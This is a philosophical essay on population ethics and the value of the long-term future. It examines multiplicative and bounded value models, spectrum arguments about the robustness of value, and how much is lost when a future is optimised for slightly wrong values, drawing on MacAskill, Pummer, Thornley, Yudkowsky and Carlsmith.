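The list of thirteen mistakes combines worries from theories that can't all be true. A hedonist doesn't think that inequality or the ownership of minds is bad in itself, and someone who thinks diversity has no value loses nothing in a future of identical lives. The list is good evidence that almost any future would be bad according to some reasonable theory, but much weaker evidence that the correct theory has as many as thirteen separate requirements.

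The other assumptions matter at least as much:

| Version of the model | Expected value | 99.99th percentile | Share of futures that are mostly great |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent factors from 0 to 1, multiplied | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.6% |
| Five factors from 0 to 1, always equal to one another, multiplied | 0.17 | 1.00 | 13% |
| Five independent factors from 0.5 to 1, multiplied | 0.24 | 0.81 | 8% |
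| Five independent factors from 0.8 to 1, multiplied | 0.59 | 0.92 | 95% |
| Thirteen independent factors from 0.8 to 1, multiplied | 0.25 | 0.56 | 30% |
| Five independent factors from 0 to 1, averaged | 0.50 | 0.92 | 62% |

If factors range from 0.8 to 1, the worst possible failure on one issue removes a fifth of a future's value, and nearly all futures with five factors are mostly great. If the worst failure removes half, only 8 per cent are. So we can't use the model to find out whether single flaws are catastrophic, because we already assume an answer when we choose the range.

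The assumption that scores are evenly spread also depends on how we measure each factor. If freedom is evenly spread between 0 and 1, the square of freedom is not, and nothing about freedom determines which of the two we should multiply. We could define a factor's score as the share of value that remains when every other factor is perfect. That would give the scores a clear meaning, but nobody has evidence about how such scores are distributed across likely futures.

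It is also doubtful that the factors are independent. A society that reasons well about the welfare of digital minds will probably also reason well about population and the use of space. MacAskill and finm (Moorhouse's username) acknowledge in *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), a forum summary and discussion of the essay, that correlation can greatly raise the expected value of the future without improving the average score on any factor. In the table, perfect correlation raises the expected value from 0.03 to 0.17, but the median is only 0.03, so most futures still do badly. If some factors conflict, as freedom and equality might, good scores on one will tend to come with bad scores on another, which makes high products rarer.

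### Reasons to multiply

The main reason to prefer a product to a sum is that some goods seem to depend on one another. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that a future of happy, free clones could fall far short of the ideal, and so could a future of happy, very diverse drones engineered to serve. If value were the average of five factors, a society with perfect freedom, knowledge, diversity and equality but no happiness would score 0.8 out of 1, which is hard to believe.

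In some theories, value is a product as a matter of arithmetic. Total welfare is the number of beings multiplied by their average welfare, so a utilitarian who fills every galaxy with beings that feel almost nothing achieves very little of the welfare that was possible.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also offer two comparisons. The first is with individual wealth, which is roughly lognormally distributed. Wealth is useful for getting other things, so this comparison has little to do with intrinsic value. The second is with a person whose life is going very well except for chronic pain or severe depression. That person's wellbeing might be closer to an ordinary person's than to that of the people with the best lives. This comparison is more relevant, because depression can take the pleasure out of friendship, work and everything else. But an ordinary life is still well worth living, so the comparison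 supports a model in which one bad factor removes perhaps half of the value, rather than one in which it can remove nearly all of it.

If value is a strict product, a future that scores zero on any factor is also no better than extinction. Few people who value diversity would accept that a galaxy of happy, free and identical people is no better than an empty one. It seems more plausible that some factors multiply and others add. Without consciousness, freedom and knowledge may be worthless, whereas happiness surely keeps some of its value in an unequal society. On a mixed view, a future needs a few essential factors to be worth much at all, but most other flaws remove only part of its value.

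### A limit on the value of the universe

On a linear view, size is one of the factors that multiply, so even a perfect society is nearly worthless if it is small. A bounded view avoids this by setting a limit that value can never exceed. For example, let x be the quantity of good things, measured in common-sense utopias that each occupy one star system, and let

v(x) = 1 − 2^(−x)

One common-sense utopia is then worth 0.5, the threshold for a mostly-great future. Two are worth 0.75, and ten are worth more than 0.999. If humanity can reach about 10^22 stars, as MacAskill assumes, the best feasible future is worth almost exactly 1.

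Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a limit like this won't help if it applies to the value of the whole universe. The universe is probably far larger than the part we can observe, and it may contain a vast number of alien civilisations. Humanity's actions would then move the total only a tiny distance along the curve, and a tiny stretch of a smooth curve is almost straight, so the view would behave like a linear one.

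This works for many curves. Suppose the value of the universe is x/(1 + x), where x is the equivalent number of common-sense utopias, and aliens already have 10^30. If humanity adds 10^22 more, the first one added contributes only about one part in 50 million more value than the last. One common-sense utopia is therefore worth about 10^(−22) of the best feasible future, just as on a linear view.

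But it doesn't work for 1 − 2^(−x). If the aliens have the equivalent of U utopias, the value that humanity adds is

v(U + x) − v(U) = 2^(−U) × (1 − 2^(−x))

The factor 2^(−U) may be extremely small, but it applies to everything humanity might do, so it cancels out when we compare human futures. A common-sense utopia is still worth half as much as the best feasible future, however many aliens there are. Although humanity's contribution is small compared with the universe, it is large enough for the curve to bend noticeably over that range. Moorhouse and MacAskill's conclusion therefore depends on the shape of the curve as well as the size of the universe.

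Under the view in this exception, good futures easily get close to the maximum value, but even a slight risk of a fairly small bad one can make extinction look better than survival. Suppose bad things cancel good ones before we apply the formula. If humanity creates ten more star systems' worth of bad things than good ones, then x = −10, and its contribution on the same scale is 1 − 2^10, or −1,023. A 0.1 per cent chance of that outcome would outweigh a 99.9 per cent chance of the best feasible future.

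### Separate limits for good and bad

The limit could instead apply to the difference that humanity makes, ignoring whatever exists elsewhere. If this limit is extremely high, the view is again nearly linear across everything humanity could do. But with the formula above, humanity gets close to the limit after settling only a few stars.

It then matters how the view combines goods and bads. Aggregating them separately means applying v to the total of goods and to the total of bads, then subtracting the second result from the first. Aggregating them jointly means subtracting the total of bads from the total of goods, then applying v to the difference. The table gives goods and bads in star systems, scaled so that one unit of bads is as bad as a common-sense utopia is good.

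| Goods | Bads | Value if aggregated separately | Value if aggregated jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.499 | 0.998 |
| Practically unlimited | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Practically unlimited | 2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| A million galaxies | A million galaxies | 0 | 0 |
| A million galaxies and one common-sense utopia | A million galaxies | 0 | 0.5 |

Moorhouse and MacAskill find separate aggregation more natural, but it makes value extraordinarily sensitive to bad things. Once goods are practically unlimited, each further star system's worth of bads halves the value of the future. In a civilisation that fills all 10^22 star systems, it takes only one part in 10^22 to bring the value down to 0.5. The same fraction of the world's wealth, which the essay puts at $400 trillion, is about four millionths of a cent. (The essay gives an even smaller amount, less than a ten-millionth of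 a cent, which seems to be a slip.)

Separate aggregation also has the strange consequence that repeating an almost perfect society can make the future nearly worthless. If a civilisation's bads are always one-millionth of its goods, it is worth more than 0.9999 with 20 star systems. If it grows without changing in any other way, its value falls to 0.5 at a million systems and 0.001 at ten million.

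In a forum comment on MacAskill and finm's summary, OscarD raises a further problem. It isn't clear whether the things we add up are moments, whole lives or something larger. A wonderfully happy person may still have an occasional headache. If we count moments, a civilisation with 10^33 such people (a hundred billion around each star) contains an enormous amount of pain, and it is worth almost nothing when one part in 10^22 is enough to ruin a future. The same civilisation may contain no bads at all, and be worth nearly 1, if we count whole lives.

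The formula also limits how much bads can count, which seems wrong. In a world with fifty star systems' worth of bads and no goods, no amount of additional suffering could lower the world's value by more than 2^(−50). Adding one wonderfully happy person, a hundred-billionth of a common-sense utopia, would raise it by nearly 8,000 times that amount. So on this view, adding that person would outweigh any amount of further torture.

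Removing the lower limit avoids this result but makes the view even fussier. If each star system's worth of bads subtracts 0.5, two are enough to cancel all the good a civilisation could ever create. Raising the upper limit doesn't help either, because the view would no longer fit the intuition that made a limit attractive. With v(x) = 1 − 2^(−x/L) and L equal to a trillion star systems, a future could contain up to a trillion star systems' worth of bads and still be worth 0.5, but one common-sense utopia would be worth less than a trillionth.

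### One limit for the balance

Joint aggregation is much more forgiving, and Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that it probably gives an easygoing view. They have several objections to it.

One is scale tipping, the jump from 0 to 0.5 in the last two rows of the table. It looks less strange if we count lives rather than galaxies. It is also unlikely to arise in practice, because in a future with two million galaxies, goods and bads would have to balance to within a few star systems out of roughly 10^18.

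What happens away from that point seems to me a worse problem than the tipping itself.

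## Whether a sound moral theory must be robust

Several of the views above make value change sharply at some point. On the threshold ordering, a change that loses a vast amount of welfare is an improvement if it raises one life by a tenth of a point. On one view with an upper limit, a single common-sense utopia raises two million galaxies from worthless to mostly great. Many people would reject a view for such implications, but that is reasonable only if a sound moral theory must be robust.

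The case for robustness starts from supervenience, the principle that two outcomes can't differ in value unless they also differ in some non-evaluative fact, so exact duplicates must be equally good. The robustness assumption extends this idea to near-duplicates. In *Sorites on What Matters* (2022), Pummer links this assumption to what the philosopher Jaegwon Kim calls similarity-based supervenience, on which outcomes can't differ greatly in value unless they differ greatly in their non-evaluative facts.

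The extension doesn't follow from the original principle, because a theory could give exact duplicates the same value but near-duplicates very different values. But similar reasoning supports both. A difference in value needs an explanation, and a trivial fact seems too slight to explain a vast difference. In one of Pummer's examples, someone deserves hell rather than heaven because of one more mild obscenity. In another, one life is vastly better than another because it contains one fewer stubbed toe. Both are very hard to believe, whatever moral theory one holds.

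Not every cut-off is like this. Someone a day short of 18 can't vote, but that is because of a law, and the existence of a law is not a slight fact. Ninety-nine grains of sand lack the property of being at least a hundred grains, but that difference in property is just the difference of one grain. A cut-off is objectionable only if a slight difference produces a further, much larger one.

One might add that we never know the facts exactly, so if value weren't robust, we could rarely be confident about how good anything is. That gives us reason to hope that value is robust, but not to believe that it is.

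### From torture to hangnails

Philosophers often test these intuitions with spectrum arguments, which move from one extreme to another by small steps that each seem acceptable. Larry Temkin's best-known spectrum argument is about pains that differ in intensity and duration. Each pain is the only significant thing in the life that contains it. Pummer states the argument roughly as follows:

1. Finite Spectrum: a finite series of pain intensities runs from torture down to a mildly annoying hangnail, and each is only just perceptibly less intense than the one before.
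2. Tradeoffs: however long a pain lasts, a slightly less intense pain is worse if it lasts long enough.
3. Transitivity: if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C.
4. Therefore, some number of years with a hangnail is worse than two years of torture.

Suppose that torture lasts two years and is a thousand times as intense as a hangnail. Pummer requires that no step be larger than the difference between a hangnail and no pain, so the series needs at least 999 steps. If doubling the duration makes up for each drop in intensity, the argument ends with a hangnail that lasts 2^1,000 years, or about 10^301. If badness is intensity multiplied by duration, a hangnail that lasts more than 2,000 years is worse than the torture.

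Most people find the conclusion very hard to accept. Temkin finds the first two premises and the denial of the conclusion so compelling that he sees strong reason to reject transitivity. But he also finds transitivity compelling, so he doesn't say that we should reject it on balance.

### Whether transitivity is to blame

Pummer replies that the claims Temkin uses against transitivity face problems even if we don't assume transitivity. Pummer calls worseness "hypersensitive" to intensity relative to duration if a slight drop in intensity can outweigh any increase in duration. This is narrower than the idea that a slight difference can make a vast difference in value. Anyone who rejects Tradeoffs must accept this narrower hypersensitivity, and Pummer thinks Tradeoffs is compelling precisely because such hypersensitivity is so hard to believe.

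But if hypersensitivity is hard to believe when we compare two pains with each other, it should also be hard to believe when we compare each with a third, such as two years of torture. Suppose pain at some intensity is worse than the torture if it lasts long enough. It would be strange if pain at a barely lower intensity could never be worse than the torture, however long it lasted. Pummer calls the principle that rules this out Tradeoffs*.

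With this principle, we can run the argument again without transitivity. Three years of torture are worse than two. So some longer period of slightly milder pain is also worse than two years of torture, and so is some still longer period of even milder pain. After 999 steps, some number of years with a hangnail is worse than two years of torture. At every step we compare the pain with the same two years of torture, so we never have to chain comparisons.

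Someone who denies the conclusion therefore has to give up something other than transitivity. If they give up transitivity and Tradeoffs* but keep Tradeoffs, the series still has the sharp boundary that made people uncomfortable. For example, long enough pain at intensity 400 could be worse than two years of torture while no amount of pain at 399 is, even though enough pain at 399 is worse than any given amount at 400.

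The argument depends on the link between the two tradeoff principles. An opponent could say that Tradeoffs* seems plausible only to people who already believe in transitivity. Pummer answers that the link has its own appeal because we should treat like cases alike. That seems right for most people, but it is less persuasive against someone who thinks that value is essentially comparative, so that how good something is can depend on what we compare it with. Such a person may say that duration matters a lot when we compare pains of similar intensity but little when we compare a hangnail with torture, which would give them a principled reason to accept Tradeoffs and reject Tradeoffs*.

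This isn't yet a good argument against transitivity. Handfield, in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, argues that on its most plausible interpretations, the comparative view makes intransitivity possible but doesn't show that it occurs. Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, raises a further problem for rejecting transitivity. He constructs spectrum arguments that mix good and bad experiences, and shows that anyone who responds to them by rejecting transitivity must say that something good is worse than something that isn't good. Without transitivity, we also can't put outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1, so a robustness principle would have no differences in value to limit.

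Pummer claims only that the spectrum argument gives at most a weak reason to reject transitivity, too weak to overcome the strong reason to accept it. He doesn't try to prove transitivity, and he ends by asking which of the remaining claims we should give up. He also assumes that hypersensitivity is implausible without showing that it is false, so his argument can't settle whether a sound theory must be robust.

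### Accepting the conclusion, or a jump

One option is to accept that enough trivial pain is worse than torture. Pummer cites several philosophers, including John Broome and Michael Huemer, who think our intuitions about very large numbers are unreliable. This defense is strong when the number is 10^301 years, but weaker for a view that multiplies intensity by duration, where the numbers can be much smaller. Two thousand years ago was the time of the Roman Empire, and many people would still choose 2,000 years with a hangnail over two years of torture. A defender can reply that torture is far more than a thousand times as intense as a hangnail. That seems plausible, but it makes the number of years needed to outweigh the torture unimaginably large again.

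Anyone who rejects the conclusion but keeps transitivity must reject Tradeoffs, unless they can fault the series itself. Pummer distinguishes two ways of rejecting Tradeoffs. On one, a longer pain is always much worse in respect of duration, but a barely perceptible drop in intensity can still outweigh any increase in duration. Pummer reasonably describes this as a kind of fanaticism about slight differences. The threshold ordering treats lives in a similar way.

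The other way is to put a limit on how much duration can matter. Suppose that a pain of intensity i that lasts t years has a badness of

i × (1 − 2^(−t))

Ten years at intensity 100 then have a badness of 99.9, while pain at intensity 99 never has a badness above 99, however long it lasts. Tradeoffs is false, so worseness is hypersensitive in Pummer's sense. Yet a 1 per cent drop in intensity never changes the badness of a pain by more than 1 per cent. A view can therefore be hypersensitive to intensity relative to duration and still satisfy the robustness assumption.

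Pummer uses a coin toss to show a different problem with the formula. In one deal, you die at once if the coin lands heads and suffer for a long time before dying if it lands tails. In the other, heads gives you a candy bar before you die, but tails makes the suffering much longer. The second deal is surely worse if the extra suffering is long enough. But on the formula, once tails guarantees twenty years of suffering at intensity 100, all further years together add less than 0.0001 to how bad the outcome is. If a candy bar is worth 0.001, the formula therefore implies that the second deal is better, however long the extra suffering lasts.

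The steps are less obviously slight for populations. Lowering a billion people from 50 to 49.9 might be a large change, even though each person loses little. Similarly, in Derek Parfit's example, the greatest mass of milk might be in a heap of bottles that each hold a single drop. Pummer avoids this problem by changing one life at a time. Suppose that ten people at 50 are better than any number at 49.9. We could lower the ten people one after another, each time adding as many people at 49.9 as we like. If every step could be an improvement, then by transitivity the whole series could be too, which contradicts the supposition. So for at least one of the ten, no number of additional lives at 49.9 makes up for that person's loss of a tenth of a point.

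Pummer defines hypersensitivity as a matter of degree, to avoid having to say what counts as "slight" or "vast". It exists whenever one small difference changes value at least as much as any number of other differences could, even though each of those is at least as large. The degree is higher when the one difference is smaller relative to the others, and when the others could together change value more. Pummer finds any degree of hypersensitivity deeply puzzling, but the formula for pain suggests that this is too strong. After ten years at intensity 100, a 1 per cent drop in intensity changes badness by about 1, while all further years together could add less than 0.1. In this case, it is hard to accept that the further years matter so little, but not that intensity matters as much as it does.

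### Heaps and vague boundaries

To many people, spectrum arguments look like the old puzzle of the heap, which philosophers call a sorites argument. Ten billion grains of sand are a heap, and removing one grain from a heap never seems to stop it being a heap. But if we remove grains one at a time, we eventually have to call a single grain a heap. Nearly everyone agrees that the argument fails somehow and that the vagueness of the word "heap" has something to do with it.

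*Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?* (Thomas 2021) gives the best defence of treating spectrum arguments in the same way. Thomas says one pleasure "outdoes" another if it is ecstatic for at least as long and has a greater total intensity. We can line up pleasures from ecstatic to barely noticeable, each slightly less intense than the last and twice as long. Each seems to outdo the one before, and outdoing is transitive, so the last should outdo the first. But the last pleasure isn't ecstatic at all. The argument must go wrong where pleasures stop being ecstatic, and it is tempting only because that boundary is vague.

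According to supervaluationism, a popular theory of vagueness, a claim is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making our words precise. Suppose we could draw the line between ecstatic and not ecstatic at any of 999 steps. The claim that a given step doesn't cross the line is then true on 998 of the 999 ways of drawing it. Each such claim is so nearly true that we mistake it for a true one, but one of them is false wherever we draw the line. Thomas shows that every spectrum argument has a sorites argument built into it, so the same explanation is always available, though he doesn't claim that it is always the best one.

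Pummer accepts that spectrum and sorites arguments can have the same structure but thinks the difference in subject matter is decisive. For some sand to be a heap is just for it to have enough grains in the right arrangement. In a borderline case, "heap" and "not a heap" are two descriptions of the same pile, and nothing depends on which we use. But whether one population is better than another seems to be a further fact, and "better" and "not better" describe different possibilities.

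This reply is strongest for someone who thinks that facts about value are independent of how people think and speak, so the dispute is partly about what moral facts are. Someone who thinks that "better" gets its content from human attitudes may expect it to have borderline cases in which nothing further is at stake. Thomas reports an argument by Miriam Schoenfield that a robust moral realist can't treat moral vagueness as a feature of language and has to locate it in the world itself, which is much more controversial.

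Pummer's other reply doesn't depend on this. When sand lies in a nearly flat sheet, adding more makes it hardly more of a heap, if at all, so we lose little by denying that extra grains can always make up for a flatter shape. But it is vastly worse if vastly more people suffer equally badly. If no number of people at one level of suffering can be as bad as a few people at a barely worse level, a slight difference in suffering outweighs a difference in numbers that matters enormously.

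Vagueness about where the jump occurs doesn't make the jump smaller. Pummer imagines a hundred worlds that are exactly alike in every non-evaluative respect, of which ninety-nine are very good and one isn't good at all. This difference would be no less troubling if it were indeterminate which world is the exception.

Thomas and Pummer can both be right, because they answer different questions. Vagueness may well explain why we are tempted to accept every step of a spectrum argument, but it doesn't follow that a theory with a large jump is acceptable once we blur the jump's location. Someone could try to smooth the jump by weighting each life by the proportion of ways of drawing the line that count it as excellent. In a series of 999 steps, that weight would fall gradually. This works if excellent lives are worth only finitely more than others. If they are lexically superior, a life with a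 weight of one in 999 still outweighs any amount of lesser goods, so the jump moves to the last place where the line could be drawn.

### Pains that are on a par

A spectrum argument also fails if some pain in the series is neither better nor worse than the one before, nor exactly as bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates the usual reason for believing in such cases with Joseph Raz's example of choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly better legal career would have to be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. Some philosophers call such options incommensurable. Ruth Chang thinks we can still compare some of them, and that they stand in a fourth relation, "on a par".

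However, Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018), in *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments*, show that blocking the argument in its most typical form requires radical incommensurability, not just the ordinary kind. Thornley (2021), in *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology*, illustrates the difference with an example about work. A job of 40 hours a week is slightly worse than one of 39 hours and 59 minutes at the same pay. A small raise for the longer job might make the two incommensurable, but a big enough raise makes the longer job better. With radical incommensurability in a spectrum argument, adding more lives at a slightly lower level can make a population incommensurable with a smaller one at the higher level, but no number of lives can make it better.

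Radical incommensurability has a practical advantage over superiority. If we may choose anything that isn't worse than an alternative, we may choose a vast number of slightly worse lives over a single slightly better one. But we may also choose the single life, however vast the other population is. Pummer considers a similar reply about pain and finds it only slightly less implausible than a jump. Herlitz (2020), in *Spectrum arguments, parity and persistency*, adds that parity blocks spectrum arguments only if it has a particular kind of persistence. Roughly, things that are on a par must sometimes, but not always, stay on a par when one of them changes.

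Even if some neighbours are on a par, we still need to know why one seemed better. Thomas thinks vagueness can explain this. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) propose instead that some populations in the series are only "almost better" than the ones before them. This relation isn't transitive, and they compare it to a voting paradox in which two of three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

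Chang's own argument for parity relies on something very like robustness. She asks us to compare Mozart with a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, from Michelangelo down to someone clearly less creative than Mozart. We can compare Mozart with the last sculptor, and Chang thinks a small difference in one respect can't make a comparable pair incomparable. She concludes that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too. Someone who finds this convincing should be uneasy about a barely perceptible difference that no quantity can make up for.

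### Thornley's dilemma

Thornley argues that these problems arise for Archimedean views as well as lexical ones. On Archimedean views, enough good lives are better than any given population, and enough bad lives are worse.

Thornley assumes separability as well as transitivity, so that adding the same lives to two populations never changes how they compare. His argument then goes as follows:

1. Any number of good lives is better than an empty world, and any number of bad lives is worse than one.
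2. So any number of good lives is better than any number of bad lives.
3. A long, turbulent life might be only just good, because its highs barely outweigh its lows. By adding one second of pain after another, we can turn it into a bad life.
4. If every comparison has an answer, there must be a last good life in this series. Any number of lives like it is better than any number of lives that contain one more second of pain.

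Critics object that lexical views make some lives strongly superior to nearly identical ones. Lexical views can avoid this only by accepting radical incommensurability. Their defenders sometimes reply that a slight change in the facts could be a large change in value, because it could be the point where a life stops being meaningful or autonomous. Thornley objects that this reply only hides the difficulty, since the two lives might still differ by only a second of pain. He makes the same objection to Archimedeans who point out that their boundary lies exactly where lives stop being good.

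The parallel is real but less close than Thornley suggests. On a total view, a life just above the boundary adds a tiny amount of value, and a life just below it adds nothing or subtracts a tiny amount. If a billion people move from one side to the other, the total falls by the badness of a billion seconds (about 32 years) of pain. The value of the population changes sign, but the change is small and exactly matches the added pain. On the threshold ordering, moving a billion people from 50 to 49.9 loses something that no amount of lesser good can replace. So the Archimedean can accept superiority between neighbours without giving up robustness, while a lexical view that respects separability can't.

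Some Archimedeans don't want to say that one second of pain can turn a good life into one that isn't good. They can say instead that there is a range of lives between good and bad, which Thornley calls weakly neutral. Adding such a life to a population makes it neither better nor worse, but doesn't leave it exactly as good as before either.

This leads to a much worse problem. Thornley assumes that if two populations are incommensurable and we make one life in the first slightly better, we can keep them incommensurable by adding enough weakly neutral lives to the second. We can start with a group of weakly neutral lives and an empty world. We then raise the lives in the group in small steps until they are all good, adding weakly neutral lives to the other side whenever that is needed to keep the two incommensurable. The good lives are then incommensurable with some large number of neutral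 ones. If we lower the lives instead, the same is true of bad lives. Because the group can be as large as we like, for any heaven and any hell there is some population of neutral lives that isn't worse than the heaven and isn't better than the hell.

An Archimedean should therefore prefer the sharp boundary. Thornley concludes that the dilemma for lexical views gives us little reason to become Archimedeans. He is right if the objection to lexical views is only that they make one life superior to a nearly identical one, since a very ordinary theory does the same, but wrong if the objection is that they make too much value depend on so small a difference.

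### Reasons to doubt robustness

Even if value never jumps, it may change so steeply that small differences can't safely be ignored. Spectrum arguments use steps of a fixed size, such as the smallest difference a person can feel, and nothing guarantees that value changes only slightly over one step.

Some slight physical differences also seem to matter a great deal. Pummer considers a patient slowly going under anaesthetic. It may be hard to say when the patient loses consciousness, but at each moment it seems there either is or isn't something it is like to be them. If this is right, a tiny physical change determines whether there is any experience at all. And if only conscious beings have lives that can go well or badly, value depends on that change too.

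A defender of robustness could reply that the patient's last, faint experience before going under is worth very little, so value can fade to nothing even if consciousness ends abruptly. That is a good answer for anaesthesia, but it doesn't cover every case, because experience needn't fade before it is lost. Suppose that consciousness requires some particular feature of the brain, and that a small change removes the feature while leaving behaviour as it was. A world of people with the feature and a world of people without it would be physically very similar, yet the first might be full of joy and grief while the second might contain no feelings at all.

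This suggests that we should assess robustness relative to facts about experience and whatever else is a serious candidate for having value, not just physical facts. The assumption is then more plausible, and the stubbed toe still counts against any theory that makes it decisive. But someone who has only a physical description of an outcome can't use robustness to infer much about its value.

The intuitions behind robustness may also be less reliable than they seem. According to Pummer, Alex Voorhoeve argues that we shouldn't trust our intuitions about Tradeoffs, while others distrust our intuitions about large numbers. Temkin rejects both suspicions. But Tradeoffs also involves large numbers. Most people have some idea of whether they would rather have a bad headache for a day or a slightly milder one for two, but no experience tells them how to compare 10^200 years of pain with twice as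 many years of slightly milder pain. Most of the steps from torture to a hangnail involve periods too long for anyone to imagine. If we distrust our reaction to the conclusion because it involves such large numbers, we should also be less sure about those steps.

The same doubt doesn't apply to the obscenity or the stubbed toe, because each case concerns one trivial fact in an otherwise familiar setting, without huge numbers or a long series. These simple cases are therefore better evidence for robustness than spectrum arguments are, but they support only a rough principle and don't show how steeply value can change.

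### Robustness as a rule of thumb

Violating robustness counts against a theory, but how much it counts varies. It counts little if little value depends on the boundary, as when a life goes from barely good to barely bad. It also counts less if something explains why the boundary is where it is. Whether a being is conscious is at least the right kind of difference to matter a great deal, but defenders of a boundary at a welfare level of 50 would have to say what someone at 49.9 lacks.

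For everyday comparisons, the rule is useful even if some fragile theory is true. Suppose a series has a thousand levels and value jumps once, somewhere near the middle. If we pick two neighbouring levels at random, the chance that the jump lies between them is one in 999. If we pick two levels a hundred steps apart, the chance is one in nine. So we can usually treat very similar outcomes as about equally good without knowing whether value has jumps, but the rule gets less reliable as small differences add up.

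These chances are based on the assumption that nothing pushes outcomes towards the boundary. A planner who wants as many people as possible to reach a welfare level of 50, using the fewest resources, will put everyone at exactly 50. If value jumps at that level, even a tiny mistake can then put all of them below it.

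## How much is lost when a future is optimised for slightly wrong values

A planner could also have perfect control over the future but slightly wrong values.

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky claims that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it reliably inherit the details of human morality. He would welcome a galaxy of strange beings with pleasures he can't imagine, but he thinks such a galaxy will exist only if someone who values it steers the future towards it.

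Yudkowsky imagines minds that lack just one human value. A mind without boredom might replay a single excellent experience until the end of time. Another might enjoy the feeling of making discoveries and finding love without caring whether it had done either. A third might make real discoveries but not value experience, so nobody would be there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky isn't sure this is possible. He claims that more than one such loss would be enough on its own to destroy all value, but not that every such loss would.

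An entry on the forum LessWrong compares optimising a future for slightly wrong values to getting one digit of a friend's ten-digit phone number wrong, which doesn't connect you to someone 90 per cent like your friend. But phone numbers are unusual, because people with similar numbers needn't have anything else in common. If you get a house number slightly wrong, you end up a few doors away. The dispute is about whether getting human values slightly wrong is more like getting a phone number wrong or a house number wrong.

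How much value is lost in these examples also depends on the axiology. A universe that repeats one blissful experience is nearly worthless on the Saturation View with a tiny reach, but it may be ideal for a hedonist with a linear view. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith says that some of his friends would accept endless repetition, or bliss inside a machine that simulates a good life. If they still accepted it after careful reflection, they would ruin the future by Yudkowsky's standards. Losing one value makes everything else worthless only if the values of different goods are at least partly multiplied together rather than added.

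### Carlsmith's version and its basis

Carlsmith gives a more exact version of the idea. If the values of two agents, A and B, would still differ slightly after reflection, we should expect a future optimised very intensely for A's values to be quite low in value according to B's. A might be a machine and B its maker, or both might be people.

This leaves open whether people with slightly different psychologies would reach different values on reflection, which Carlsmith treats as a separate question. If reflection made everyone agree, value could still be fragile in his sense, but your neighbour's ideal future would pose no danger.

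The usual reason for believing the claim is an argument called extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says roughly that aiming at a proxy for what you want can go badly wrong. Carlsmith reconstructs it roughly like this:

1. Among familiar futures, those that are good by A's values are usually good by B's too.
2. Intense optimisation searches a much larger range of futures, most of them unlike anything familiar.
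3. In that larger range the correlation breaks down, so the fact that a future is best for A tells us nothing about its value for B.
4. B should therefore expect A's favourite future to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter, which is to say worthless.

As stated, the argument applies to any difference in values, however small. Carlsmith points out that it implies two classical utilitarians with slightly different ideas of the best pleasure would each ruin the future by the other's standards. You might also ruin it by the standards you held before reading a certain book. He doesn't accept this conclusion, and he thinks many people would produce something far better than a universe of paperclips, the standard example of a worthless future. He also admits that the argument isn't conclusive, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the correlation breaks down.

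Optimising for slightly wrong values can lose only a little value. Suppose A and B each score every possible future, and their scores are jointly normal (the two-dimensional version of a bell curve) with a correlation of 0.9. On average, A's favourite future will then give B 90 per cent of the improvement over a random future that B's own favourite would give, however many futures they choose from.

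The result is very different if A's errors have a fatter tail than B's scores. Suppose that A's score for a future is B's score plus an independent error, that B's scores form a bell curve, and that the errors follow a power law. As the search covers more futures, the one A scores highest will almost certainly have an enormous error, and its expected score under B will fall back to the average, which is the strongest form of extremal Goodhart.

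But many people who worry about missing the best future think that value itself has a fat tail. If B's scores follow a power law with α = 1, and the errors follow the same law but are a tenth as large, A's favourite will also be B's about ten times in eleven. A fat tail means that few futures come close to the best one, but it also makes the best one easier to find with slightly wrong values, provided that the errors don't have an even fatter tail.

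### Two goods

The loss also depends on how B's values combine different goods. Suppose a civilisation divides one unit of resources between two goods, x and y. A values each unit of x at 0.51 and each unit of y at 0.49, while B reverses these weights. A puts everything into x, which is worth 0.49 to B. B could have had at most 0.51, so B gets 96 per cent of the maximum, even though A optimises without limit and produces none of B's favourite good.

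Now suppose that B's value is x^0.99 × y^0.01 and that A cares only about x. B would put 99 per cent of the resources into x and 1 per cent into y. A would put everything into x, which moves only 1 per cent of the resources but reduces B's value to zero. The table shows some variations.

| What A maximises | B's value | Amount of y that A leaves | What B gets, as a share of its best |
|---|---|---|---|
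| 0.51x + 0.49y | 0.49x + 0.51y | 0 | 96% |
| x^0.51 × y^0.49 | x^0.49 × y^0.51 | 0.49 | 99.9% |
| x | 0.99x + 0.01y | 0 | 100% |
| x | x^0.99 × y^0.01 | 0 | 0% |
| x^0.999999 × y^0.000001 | x^0.99 × y^0.01 | 0.000001 | 92% |
| x, but a tiny amount of y is out of A's reach | x^0.99 × y^0.01 | 10^(−22) | 64% |

When A and B disagree only about weights, as in the first two rows, B loses less if the goods are multiplied than if they are added, because A's values then also require some of each. B loses everything only when A gives a factor no weight at all. If A gives y even a millionth of the weight, B gets 92 per cent. The future is still mostly great for B even if y survives around only one of the 10^22 stars that humanity might reach.

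These last figures are so high because B gives y very little weight. If B's value were x^0.5 × y^0.5, putting a millionth of the resources into y would achieve only 0.2 per cent of B's maximum value.

A could also care a little about B. Carlsmith suggests that this niceness is an easy way to make fragility false, though he warns that the details matter. Suppose A gives 99 per cent of the weight to x and 1 per cent to B's value, which is x^0.99 × y^0.01. A then puts about a ten-thousandth of the resources into y, and B gets 96 per cent of its best. But if B's value is instead linear in y alone, A's 1 per cent concern has no effect, because each unit of resources still adds more to A's value when spent on x.

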